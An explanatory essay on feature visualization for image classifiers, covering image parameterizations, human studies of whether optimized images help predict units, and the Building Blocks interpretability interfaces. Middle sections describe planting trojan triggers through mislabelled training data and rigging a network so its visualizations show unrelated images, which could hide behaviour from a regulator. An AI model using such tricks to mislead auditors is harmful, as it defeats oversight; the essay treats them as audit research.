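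Pixel grids of different sizes can produce the same effect as waves. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025), the image is a sum of grids from 1 by 1 up to 224 by 224 pixels, each enlarged to full size, and the finished pictures show the same 1/f² fall-off. Every grid can contribute to a broad change, but only the largest can produce the finest detail, so broad shapes again change faster. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same construction, starting from 8 by 8, to make images for a model that handles both pictures and text.

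Colour needs separate treatment because the wave transform handles each colour channel by itself, while the red, green and blue values of a pixel rise and fall together. Wronski (2020), in *dimensionality reduction for image and texture set compression*, explains that stronger light on a surface raises all three. Olah and his co-authors measured the 3 by 3 covariance matrix Σ of the colours in the training photographs and factored it by a *Cholesky decomposition*, Σ = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. Multiplying three uncorrelated numbers by L gives red, green and blue values that vary together as they do in photographs.

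Lucid's code uses a different kind of square root of the covariance. In 2020 Alexander Chebykin pointed out, in the Stack Overflow thread *how to calculate correlation of colours in a dataset*, that the matrix in the code cannot be a Cholesky factor because it has no zeros above the diagonal. He multiplied it by itself and recovered the covariance he had measured, up to a constant. Under plain gradient ascent the two versions take identical steps, because the steps depend only on the product of the matrix and its transpose. Under Adam the steps can differ a little.

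The matrix in the code is also easier to interpret than a Cholesky factor. Its first column, (0.26, 0.27, 0.27), changes brightness. The second, (0.09, 0.00, −0.09), sets red against blue, and the third, (0.02, −0.05, 0.03), sets green against purple. The same size step in z changes brightness about 3.6 times as much as the red–blue contrast and 7.5 times as much as the green–purple one. The colours therefore develop more slowly than the shapes, which is consistent with the dull look of images stopped after 512 steps.

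Using pixels as coordinates affects the result, because the "steepest" direction depends on how one measures the length of a step. *Feature Visualization* compares three measures for the same objective, and the steepest step under each raises the activation. If one limits the largest change to any single pixel, the steepest step changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and fine noise increases. The usual sum of squared changes gives the ordinary gradient. Measuring length in the decorrelated coordinates reduces the noise.

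### Faster, or somewhere else?

The new coordinates produced much better-looking images sooner, although Olah and his co-authors warn that fair comparisons are difficult because each method needs its own settings. They left open whether the coordinates only speed up optimization, so that ascent on pixels would reach the same image given enough steps, or also act as a regularizer by leading to a different maximum. Ascent on pixels was still improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so they had no converged result to compare. The new coordinates reduced fine patterns even without any other regularizers, and they took this as a sign of regularization.

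But both explanations predict less noise if the run stops early. With Adam, a wave takes about 2,560 steps to cover the distance that a wave 100 times broader covers in 26, so the fine patterns may not have had time to grow. Stopping early would then act as a regularizer even if both methods led to the same final maximum, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart than they sound. A decisive test would start both methods from the same noise and run them to convergence. The question was still open in 2025, when *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* described the wave form as "potentially altering the basins of attraction".

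Later work shows that the scaling slows the build-up of noise but does not prevent it. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used wave coordinates to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs have. They did not see this in VGG, an older network, and suspect that the boost to low frequencies stops working in very deep models. They therefore fixed the strength of every wave and optimized only its position. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a study of images optimized from a starting photograph, found this too restrictive for InceptionV1 and kept the 2017 coordinates, which are also the default in Lucent, a version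 of Lucid for the programming framework PyTorch.

How much the coordinates matter also depends on whether a person or a program has to interpret the image. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) set out to recover the objective an image had been optimized for from the finished image, and compared pixels, unscaled waves and scaled waves. The images differed visibly in quality, but the recovered objectives were equally good. The noisy images apparently hold as much information about the objective as the clearer ones, but in a form that people cannot use.

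### Other descriptions of an image

*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (July 2018), by Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah, took the idea further. The stored numbers can describe almost anything, provided that the step from the numbers to the image is differentiable, so that the gradient can pass back through it. According to the essay, the choice of what they describe can make the optimization easier, change the sizes of the basins of attraction, rule out some images, or let the program optimize something other than an image, such as a solid object. The essay's six examples differ a good deal in how much they reveal about the network.

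The first example is the shared coarse part that keeps eyes and swirls in place in the 2017 sequences that blend one channel into another. With σ for the sigmoid, frame i is:

$$P^i = \sigma\big(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

A toy problem in the essay shows why sharing part of the parameterization aligns the frames. Two numbers x and y are each optimized to minimize (z² − 1)², which has minima at 1 and −1. If they start at x = 0.1 and y = −0.02 and are optimized separately, x goes to 1 and y to −1. Now let x = u + s and y = v + s, with s shared, so that the gradient for x also changes y through s. Here AAᵀ has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, so the gradient for x moves y half as far as it moves x. This is enough to carry y across zero, and both end at 1. The objective is the same, but the outcomes in which x and y agree now have larger basins of attraction. The shared part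 couples the frames in the same way. Because this alignment comes from the parameterization, an eye that stays in the same place across frames is not evidence about the network.

Style transfer is the example that bears on what a network has learned. The program optimizes an image so that its activations match those of a content photograph position by position, while its Gram matrices match those of a painting. Nearly everyone used VGG for this because other networks gave poor results. One proposed explanation was that VGG is so large that it keeps information other networks discard. Another was that the others shrink the grid too aggressively and lose information about position. Mordvintsev and his co-authors suspected that the checkerboard patterns in the gradients of most modern networks made the optimization difficult. When they optimized scaled waves instead of pixels and changed nothing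 else, InceptionV1 produced an attractive result.

The code for this example repaints a photograph of Big Ben in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, once with scaled waves and twice with pixels. The first pixel run changes only the coordinates, and the second also drops the random transformations. Both pixel runs still mix the photograph with the painting, but the developers judge them clearly worse than the wave run, and an enlarged detail from the second shows checkerboard artifacts. The better result with waves counts against the view that lost information is the main obstacle to style transfer, at least for this network, because no choice of coordinates could restore information that InceptionV1 had discarded. It does not show that InceptionV1 matches VGG, because the developers judged quality only by eye.

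The third example replaces the pixels with a small network called a *compositional pattern producing network*, or CPPN, which takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. Applied to a grid of points, it gives an image at any resolution. The optimizer adjusts the network's weights. Each weight affects the whole picture, so broad patterns appear before details, and deeper CPPNs give finer detail. The results look like paintings made with beams of light, and interpolating between the weights of two CPPNs gives an attractive animation. Much of this look comes from the CPPN, which can produce only some images. Learning something about the unit under study would require comparing its activation on these images with its activation on ordinary ones, and the essay gives no such figures. *Neural Painters* (2019) similarly restricts the image to brushstrokes, which it uses to paint ImageNet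 classes.

### Transparency and solid objects

When a picture maximizes a single neuron, the viewer cannot tell which parts of it matter and which are filler. To separate them, Mordvintsev and his co-authors gave every pixel an opacity I_a between 0 and 1 and blended the image I with a background BG:

$$O = I_{rgb} \cdot I_a + BG \cdot (1 - I_a)$$

"Differentiable Image Parameterizations" (2018) places the partly transparent image over a new random background at every optimization step. An area can then be transparent without lowering the neuron's activation only if its content hardly matters. If the background were always black, a transparent area would only mean that black activates the neuron. Photographs and several kinds of noise worked about equally well as backgrounds, and the paper uses smooth noise. Because an opaque image gives the optimizer full control over the input, it would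 make everything opaque unless transparency were rewarded. The new objective therefore multiplies the old one by one minus the average opacity.

Suppose the activation is 100 and the average opacity is 0.5, for a score of 50. If clearing an area lowers the average opacity to 0.4 and the activation to 90, the score rises to 54 (90 × 0.6). If the activation falls to 80 instead, the score drops to 48. An area therefore stays opaque when clearing it would reduce the activation enough to lower the score.

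This example reveals something about the unit because it tests the effect of replacing part of the picture. A viewer can see, for instance, whether a neuron needs the fur around an eye or only the eye. But the boundary of the replaced area depends on the formula for the penalty, and real surroundings might strengthen or suppress the response in ways that smooth noise would not reveal. The method is of little use for whole channels, since their images fill up with copies of the preferred pattern anyway. Fel and colleagues object to the extra computation and programming it requires. They average the gradients from all the optimization steps and show the areas where these were strongest. This avoids the extra work but doesn't measure what happens when a part is missing.

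The last two examples are about solid objects. Computer graphics represents a solid as a mesh of triangles, with a flat image, the *texture*, wrapped around it in patches. Painting an ordinary optimized image onto the Stanford Bunny, a standard test model, leaves seams between the patches and patterns that vary in size and direction. Mordvintsev and his co-authors instead rendered the bunny from a random camera angle at every step, ran the rendering through the network and traced the gradient back to the texture's pixels, which made the seams disappear. The shape stays fixed, and the texture can have any resolution.

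The network receives only flat pictures of the solid object, and the essay draws no conclusion from the bunny about what any unit detects. In the closest precedent, Athalye and colleagues had used random views in the same way to make objects that fool classifiers from many angles.

Style transfer onto the bunny uses the same renderings. Because the program optimizes one view at a time, comparing each view alone with *Starry Night* would put stars in every view. To avoid this, the program compares the painting with a running average of the Gram matrices from recent views, while the gradient flows only through the current view. The method handles textures of more than 10 million pixels on a single consumer graphics card. The content objective keeps the bunny's eyes visible as star-like swirls. One of the textured bunnies, in the style of Fernand Léger, was 3D printed in coloured sandstone.

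Researchers have since replaced the classifier with other networks. *Mean-Shift Distillation for Diffusion Mode Seeking* (2025) uses the gradient from Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, to optimize either a network that maps points to colours or a 3D volume. The purpose is to produce the object, not to find out what a unit inside Stable Diffusion detects.

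## Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

*Feature Visualization* claims that optimization shows "what a model is really looking for", because it separates the causes of a unit's response from things that only correlate with them. The evidence in 2017 was a handful of channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had interpreted themselves. Starting in 2020, researchers in Tübingen, Germany, tested the claim on other people. They reasoned that someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image.

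Feature Visualization (2017) advises making several different images for a unit, checking them against photographs, and looking at photographs from the whole range of the unit's activations. This advice answers much of what later work found, though it answers some findings much better than others. The circuits articles later collected several further kinds of evidence for their curve detectors.

### Choosing between two photographs

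Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first of these experiments on InceptionV1. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel, and on the other, nine that activate it least. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. Participants had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were either images generated by the 2017 method or photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline.

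In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% (±4) of trials with the optimized images and 92% (±2) with the photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. Without any reference images, they scored close to chance. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with the same set-up, 23 people scored 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, they got 64% right with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph.

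The results gave little support to two common suspicions about the 2017 images. Participants who knew the technique, or at least this kind of network, did no better than lay people. Channels that the 2017 appendix had picked out as easy to interpret gave slightly higher scores than random ones, but the difference was not significant. With so few participants, the study could have missed small differences, though it would probably have detected large ones.

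The experiment favours photographs in one respect, because a participant who wrongly decides that the 2017 essay's stripe channel detects baseballs will still pick the right photograph. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of an explanation is to describe how a unit behaves on natural images. This seems right for most practical uses, but it means the task can't show whether a participant has identified what activates the unit or only something that often appears with it, which is the distinction the 2017 claim was about.

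The essay's defence holds up fairly well, since Olah and his co-authors printed photographs next to their optimized images and told readers to use both. But the result makes the photographs the more important of the two, so a reader with time for only one kind of image should use the photographs.

### Covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), by largely the same group, tested the causal claim directly. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered by the average colour of the pixels underneath. In one copy the square is where it lowers the activation most, and in the other it is where it leaves the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. Someone who has learned that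 the unit responds to stripes should pick the copy in which the stripes are visible, whatever else the square hides.

The researchers recruited 323 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the two first authors also answered every trial as experts. Each recruit saw one of five kinds of reference material:

- nine optimized images, made to differ from one another;
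- the photographs that activate the unit most;
- a mixture of five photographs and four optimized images;
- photographs in which everything except the most important patch was blurred;
- no reference images at all.

People with no reference images chose correctly in 60% of trials. Optimized images raised this to 67%, and the other three kinds of material gave 66% to 67%. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, and only the group without references differed significantly from the rest. Two simple rules that ignore the unit did nearly as well, at 63% each. One is to always choose the copy in which the main object stays visible, and the other is to choose the copy whose square hides the least varied region.

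These numbers leave little room for any method to stand out. The experts, who had designed the task, were only 1 to 6 points better than the recruits, so a small advantage for one kind of image could easily go undetected. The square is also crude. It covers about a sixth of a picture 224 pixels wide, which may be enough to hide the stripes and the ball together, and the researchers list its fixed size and shape among the study's limits. Still, the data show no sign of the advantage claimed in 2017, that optimization reveals causes that photographs obscure.

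The mixed group matters most for the essay's defence because its participants saw optimized images and photographs side by side, as the essay recommends. They did no better than people who saw only one kind, but they took only a few seconds on each trial. The researcher who interpreted the dog-fur channel in 2017 used several images and searched for photographs that could prove the interpretation wrong, which no participant had the chance to do. The experiment is therefore better evidence about looking at such pictures, as most readers of the essays do, than about using them to investigate a unit.

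### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 is small by current standards. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, since they have more units and could give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with Borowski's task on nine networks, ranging from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million images collected from the web. One was a "robust" version of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers tested 767 units, including 84 drawn at random from each network, and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

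With photographs as references, people got about 80% right on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were somewhat harder. Scores with optimized images were lower on every network and tended to fall as the networks became more accurate classifiers. With optimized images, people did much better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, which fits the view that adversarial patterns spoil such images. Even on the robust network, they still did far better with photographs.

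Part of the gap may come from how the optimized images were made. Researchers had tuned the method mainly on InceptionV1, and its settings may not suit other networks. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term for each network so that the images activated their units to a comparable degree, but they kept the rest of the method. They did not use a published procedure for vision transformers because they found one of its steps hard to justify. The comparison between networks is therefore less reliable for optimized images than for photographs.

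Their most damaging result applies to both photographs and optimized images as references. In the ordinary task, people choose between two photographs from the very ends of the unit's range. For two networks, the researchers also used photographs from slightly less extreme points, starting with the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimized images. The activations form a single smooth hump, with no separate peak at the top, which makes it less likely that scores fell because moderate activations come from a different kind of image than the references show.

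The reference photographs in the experiment all came from the extreme end of the range, so the result doesn't test the essay's advice to look at moderate activations too. It does count against the common habit of showing only the top nine photographs. It would be easy to test, with the same task, whether people do better after seeing photographs from the whole range.

### Finding a planted cause

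In all these experiments, the researchers knew which images activated a unit, but not for certain what it responds to. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by teaching a network associations they had chosen themselves. They retrained a ResNet-50 for two passes through training data in which a small share of the images had false labels. The network learned twelve *trojans*, false associations between a trigger and a class, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

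| Kind of trigger (four each) | Example | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley emoji makes it "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| The whole photograph redrawn in a certain style | Elephant skin makes it "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| An object that is really in the scene | A fork makes it "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

The test is whether a person can work out what the trigger is from an interpretability tool's output. Half of the pasted and redrawn triggers work on only one kind of photograph. For example, a green star makes the network label a photograph of a wallet "orangutan".

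Optimization ought to suit such a case, because an optimizer can in principle draw the smiley that produces "bullfrog", while photographs can reveal the link only if one of them contains that smiley. Casper and colleagues tried seven methods that construct images. Four were versions of the Distill technique. These described the image by either scaled waves or a CPPN, and optimized it for either the target class or the ten inner neurons that contribute most to that class. The researchers made 100 images with each method and kept the ten that best met the objective.

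A different method did best on average. It adjusts the code of an image generator until the resulting patch, pasted into many photographs, changes the label the network gives them. As a group, the seven methods did better than tools that mark the important pixels of a given image, but the researchers conclude that the methods leave much room for improvement.

Optimized images can be accurate even when they don't help people predict a unit well. The "cicada" logit responds to cicadas, so an image full of insects correctly shows something that activates it, and the fork is only one more facet. But poor predictions do mean that someone auditing a network could look at a faithful image of a class and miss what they most need to know.

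Checking against dataset examples helps little when the dataset doesn't contain the trigger. A better check is to paste the suspected trigger into new photographs and see whether the network's label changes. SNAFUE, one of the two methods that Casper and colleagues added, takes a similar approach. It searches for natural images that fool the network when pasted into other photographs, so a person can recognize and describe what it finds.

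### Networks built to mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to build a network whose optimized images have nothing to do with its behaviour. The first uses a small classifier to tell optimized images from photographs, which is easy because optimization starts with noise and ends with something that still doesn't look like a photograph.

Say the network has a unit for feathers, with activation f, and a unit for donuts, with activation d. The researchers add a classifier whose output z is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image, and a new unit A that takes the place of the feather unit:

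$$A = \max(0,\; d - kz) + \max(0,\; f - k(1 - z))$$

Here k is any constant larger than both activations. For example, the donut activation d could be 7, the feather activation f could be 3 and k could be 100. For a photograph (z = 1), the first term is zero and A is 3. For an optimized image (z = 0), the second term is zero and A is 7. The gradient flows only through the donut term, so optimizing an image for A produces a donut, even though A equals the feather activation for every ordinary photograph.

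Geirhos and colleagues altered the whole last layer of InceptionV1 so that every class got the picture of another class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier they added got a few images wrong. They also made the optimizer draw the *Mona Lisa* by replacing the donut unit with a filter of their own.

The second way needs no classifier, because optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added a component to a layer of ResNet-50 that switches on only above the highest activation natural images produce. Optimization switches it on, and it then controls what the image becomes. This gave all 512 units of the layer nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

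Both tricks require access to the network's weights. A company that wanted to hide something from a regulator would have that access, but there is no reason to suspect that anyone tampered with the networks in the Distill essays. The essay's defence works well here, because the photographs that activate unit A show feathers while the optimized image shows a donut, so anyone who compares them will notice that something is wrong. The protection isn't complete, because Nanfack and colleagues (2024), whom Geirhos and colleagues cite, changed which photographs activate a unit most without changing its optimized image.

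A check on InceptionV1 as Google trained it matters more for the essays. If an optimized image of a class shows what the network uses in photographs of that class, it should activate similar channels to those photographs throughout the layers. Geirhos and colleagues measured this by rank correlation, scaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and similarity rose only in the last third.

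Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images, which goes a little further than their measurement supports. An optimized image has odd colours and lacks a photograph's background, such as a kitchen floor or sofa, so one would expect many channels to respond differently to it even if the ears and whiskers are right. The researchers accept this for the early layers but fairly object that the middle layers, which the 2017 essay says detect patterns and parts of objects, should respond more similarly to the two kinds of image than they do. The result is strong evidence against treating an optimized image as a stand-in for a photograph, and weaker evidence against the narrower claim that it contains something the unit responds to. Photographs pass the check by definition, so the advice to consult them still holds.

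Their third argument is mathematical. They treat a unit as a function f from images to numbers, and a visualization as four facts about it: the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and the two activations. A user turns these facts into a prediction g(x) for every other image x. With no understanding at all, one can always predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation, and this is never wrong by more than half the range. Their first theorem says that no rule for using the four facts can guarantee anything better. For any unit f there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualization for which the rule's prediction g satisfies

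$$\max_x |f'(x) - g(x)| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The proof is easy to follow for a unit whose input is a single number between 0 and 1, and whose activation is lowest, 0, at one end and highest, 1, at the other. One such unit stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises to 1. Another starts rising immediately, reaches 1 at 0.5 and stays there. Their visualizations are identical, but at 0.5 one gives 0 and the other 1, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The theorem also covers trained neural networks and functions that only ever rise. A second theorem shows that the four facts can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. A guarantee exists only for extremely simple functions, such as a constant.

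The result depends on the user having only one highest and one lowest point, without diverse images or photographs from the middle of the range. The error is the worst over all possible images, nearly all of which are noise that no camera would produce. Every function of the given type also counts as a candidate, however unlikely training would be to produce it. Borowski's participants faced a question close to the one in the second theorem, and with optimized images they answered correctly 72% to 82% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of correct answers but allows people to be right much more often than chance.

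Geirhos and colleagues point out that it applies equally to the top few photographs and to optimized images, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The essay's advice to look across the whole range helps because each additional photograph with a known activation rules out some of the candidates, though never all. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always together with other methods.

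### Better pictures since 2021

An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems makes the same recommendation for a different reason. Researchers keep a change to the method if it makes the pictures easier to read, and drop it otherwise. The essay compares this to trying one statistical analysis after another until a result becomes significant. Because the procedure selects for readable pictures, their readability is not evidence that the network itself is readable. The essay suggests that, at best, the pictures show the most intelligible aspect of what a unit does.

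The comparison is a good one, and it is relevant to newer methods, which aim for more natural images. Fel and colleagues fixed the strength of every wave that makes up the image, to keep it close to natural photographs without training a generator. They report clearly better results than earlier methods, both by eye and on a benchmark they built to compare such methods, and they have published images for every ImageNet class.

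*VITAL* (2025) goes further towards real photographs by aligning the distribution of values for the optimized image with that of real images. It uses *sort matching*, which puts both sets of values in order and compares them rank by rank, because matching only averages and variances would oversimplify real images. The target network classifies the resulting images correctly more often than those made with Fel's method. VITAL also leads all earlier methods by a wide margin when the images are scored with CLIP, a different network.

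*VITAL* also reports two studies in which people found its images to be more understandable descriptions of given labels or images than the alternatives. This is progress on readability, though the paper says the field still lacks agreed measures. Borowski's study tested something different, whether people could predict how a unit would respond to a photograph they had not seen. If people judge optimized images against real photographs, an image of plain stripes for the baseball channel would probably score badly, even if stripes are exactly what the channel responds to.

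## The Building Blocks of Interpretability, 2018

Feature visualization can show what a channel detects, but not whether the channel influenced the network's answer. Olah and Satyanarayan identified this gap in the 2017 work in their blog post announcing the next essay, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The essay combines feature visualization with two tools that researchers had mostly studied separately: attribution, and *matrix factorization*, which summarizes a layer's activations in a few groups. Its running example is a photograph of a puppy beside a kitten. InceptionV1 ranks "Labrador retriever" above "tiger cat", and Olah and his co-authors wanted to show how a detector for floppy ears contributed to that ranking.

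### A picture for every activation

The network's raw response at the puppy's ear is a list of numbers. Learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", to use the blog post's example, doesn't help even an expert. A *semantic dictionary* replaces the number 538 with that channel's optimized image and sorts the channels by activation. The Lucid notebook that builds one shows images for the four most active channels at each position of mixed4d, with a bar under each image to show how active the channel is. The images change as the reader moves the mouse over the photograph, and the floppy-ear detector appears at the ear. Computing the images for a whole layer takes a few hours on a graphics card, so the developers supplied them ready-made for mixed3a to mixed5a.

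Olah and his co-authors considered labelling the channels with words and decided against it. InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how far the ear droops, how long it is and what surrounds it, and labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Other channels may detect something that people recognize but have no name for, such as the column of light where the sun hits rippling water. They expected that some might match nothing people know.

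In any one photograph most channels are only moderately active, and experiments by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed that optimized images are a poor guide to such cases. The floppy-ear picture beside a moderate activation may therefore suggest an ear when the channel is responding to something else. The essay allows for other kinds of picture in the dictionary, so photographs could be shown beside the optimized image.

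The same idea works for a whole activation vector. The program optimizes one image for the combination of channels active at each position and lays the images out as a grid over the photograph. In mixed3a the grid shows edges, and in mixed4d it shows parts such as ears and snouts. Every tile looks equally vivid, so the essay scales each tile's area by the size of the activation vector, which makes tiles smaller where the network detected little. The grid describes a single photograph, and a year later *Activation Atlas* averaged such vectors over many images.

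### Activation times gradient

For attribution, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the group's usual estimate. With a for the activation of channel c at position (x, y), and z_k for the logit of class k, it reads:

$$\text{attribution}_{x,y,c} = a_{x,y,c} \cdot \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial a_{x,y,c}}$$

This is how much the logit would fall if the unit were turned off, assuming the slope stayed at its current value until the activation reached zero.

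An invented example shows why the most active channel need not matter most. Suppose four channels respond at the puppy's ear as follows:

| Channel | Activation | Gradient of "Labrador retriever" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 8.0 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Floppy ear | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| Snout | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Cat's eye | 2.0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

The semantic dictionary lists fur first, but the floppy ear contributes four and a half times as much to the Labrador logit. This is because fur has little weight as evidence for a Labrador, which makes sense since kittens have fur too. If the gradient of "tiger cat" with respect to the fur channel were 0.06, fur would add 0.48 to the "tiger cat" logit and, on balance, slightly favour the cat.

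The blog post describes the floppy ear as raising the *probability* of "Labrador retriever", but the published code takes the gradient of the logit. Evidence against "tiger cat" also raises that probability, so explaining why one class won requires the difference between a channel's contributions to the two logits. The essay's opening figure therefore compares the two classes channel by channel.

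The formula gives one number for every neuron, which is too many to read. *Spatial attribution* adds up the contributions of all the channels at each position. The result resembles a *saliency map*, a heat map of the pixels that mattered, but it shows positions in a hidden layer. Olah and his co-authors objected to ordinary saliency maps because a single pixel means little by itself and its value changes with the brightness of the photograph, and because each map shows only one class at a time. Their interface computes the contribution of each position to all 1,000 classes and compresses the results into an overlay on the grid of tiles. Moving the mouse to the ear lists the classes it supports most. The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so the reader can also see which positions in an earlier layer contributed to the ear in a later one.

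*Channel attribution* instead adds up one channel's contributions over all positions, so the floppy-ear detector gets a single score for the whole photograph. Clicking on the channel shows the earlier channels that fed it and the later ones it supported. At the time, Been Kim and colleagues at Google were working on a similar method that used learned combinations of channels rather than single ones.

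Both sums lose information. Spatial attribution shows that the ear's position mattered but not which detector there was responsible. Channel attribution shows which detectors mattered but not where, and it can also hide a channel's effects completely. If a channel adds 1.5 to the logit at the puppy's ear and subtracts 1.5 at the kitten's, its total is zero.

The spatial maps also depend on an adjustment, described in a footnote, that evens out the gradients of max pooling. If the ear detector has activations of 3.0 and 2.9 at two neighbouring positions and the pooled value has a gradient of 0.6, the first position normally gets 0.6 and the second gets 0. Olah and his co-authors instead divided the gradient in proportion to the activations, giving about 0.31 and 0.29, and separately cancelled the checkerboard pattern that strided pooling leaves. This makes the maps much easier to read, but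 the redistributed gradients are no longer the network's true rates of change, since a small rise at the second position would not change the pooled value.

### Six groups in place of 100,000 activations

Even the hundreds of channels in a layer are too many for a reader to take in at once. But many channels respond together and many hardly respond at all, so a few well-chosen groups could describe most of the layer's activity.

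To find the groups, the program writes the layer as a table with one row for each position and one column for each channel, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx S\,C$$

For a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels, A has 196 rows and 512 columns. With six groups, S has 196 rows and 6 columns, and each column is a heat map of how strongly one group is present at each position. C has 6 rows and 512 columns, and each row gives the amount of each channel in one group. Each row of C is a direction, so an image can be optimized for it. S and C together hold 4,248 numbers, compared with 100,352 in A.

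The essay uses *non-negative* matrix factorization (NMF), in which no entry of S or C may be negative. Groups can therefore only be added together, so each tends to correspond to something present in the photograph. Without this rule, the program could describe the ear as a whole dog's head minus a snout and an eye. The rule suits the activations, which are never negative. It makes the approximation less close for the same number of groups, but the authors thought this worthwhile because the groups seemed, judging by eye, more independent and more meaningful.

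With Lucid, the program sorts six groups in mixed4d from left to right by where in the photograph each is strongest, and prints how much each contributes to two logits. The differences in the last column are my own subtraction, rounded:

| Group, from left to right | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
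| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

The decision for the dog comes mainly from the first two groups, and the last two favour the cat. Group 3 counts against both classes, but more against the cat, so on balance it helps the Labrador. Group 4 supports both about equally. If one of the groups represents the floppy ear, it is probably among the first two, but the program doesn't name the groups, so a person has to identify them from the heat maps and images. The notebook also doesn't print the two logits, so a reader can't check how close the sums come to the network's real scores.

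Each photograph needs its own factorization, and the groups from one photograph don't correspond to the groups from another. Fel (2023), in *CRAFT*, instead applied NMF to a class's training photographs, for instance those of chain saws, so that the same groups serve for the whole class. CRAFT also replaces the gradient in its overall ranking of groups with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from varying each group. Goetschalckx, Fel and colleagues (2024) count NMF, along with sparse autoencoders, among the methods that learn a new set of directions for a layer.

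The program can factorize different quantities, depending on what the reader wants to know. Factorizing the activations gives groups that describe what the network detected. Factorizing the gradients would show what would change the network's answer, and factorizing the attributions would show what caused its current answer. The essay factorizes the activations, so a detector with a small activation but a large influence can be lost in the approximation error. In the invented table, fur would shape the groups more than the floppy ear would.

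Olah and his co-authors also tried to make the groups of one layer build up into the groups of the next. They split each activation among the later groups in proportion to the absolute size of its attribution to each, so an activation of 6 with attributions of 2 and −1 to two later groups becomes a 4 and a 2. They then factorized the enlarged table. They were not confident in this method and expected something better to replace it.

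The aim was to keep the display "human-scale", and later evidence supports limiting its size. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) reports human studies in which explanations became much less useful in practice beyond 32 concepts, while existing methods used hundreds or even thousands. Six groups are well within that limit, which a layer's full list of channels far exceeds.

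### A grammar of interfaces, and Lucid

The essay treats its diagrams as a few examples from a large set and proposes a grammar for describing the rest. An interface consists of elements, each showing some *content*, such as activations or attributions, in some *style*, such as optimized images or ordinary charts. The content sits on a *substrate*, which is a layer of the network broken into *atoms* (neurons, positions, channels or groups). *Operations* filter the content or project it onto another substrate.

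In the opening figure, the substrate is mixed4d and the atoms are its channels. The first element shows the channels as optimized images. The next operation filters them by their attribution to the two classes, which leaves the floppy-ear detector and a few others. When the reader points at a channel, the last element shows its activations as a heat map. Changing one of these choices gives a different interface. For instance, using groups instead of channels as the atoms gives the display of six groups.

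The grammar also suggests interfaces that nobody had built. Koh and Liang had published a method in 2017 for estimating which training photographs most influenced a classification. If the training photographs are treated as another substrate, one can also ask which of them caused the floppy-ear detector to respond, or caused that detector to count in favour of "Labrador retriever". Another interface could compare two networks, or one network at two stages of training, though someone would first have to work out which units correspond.

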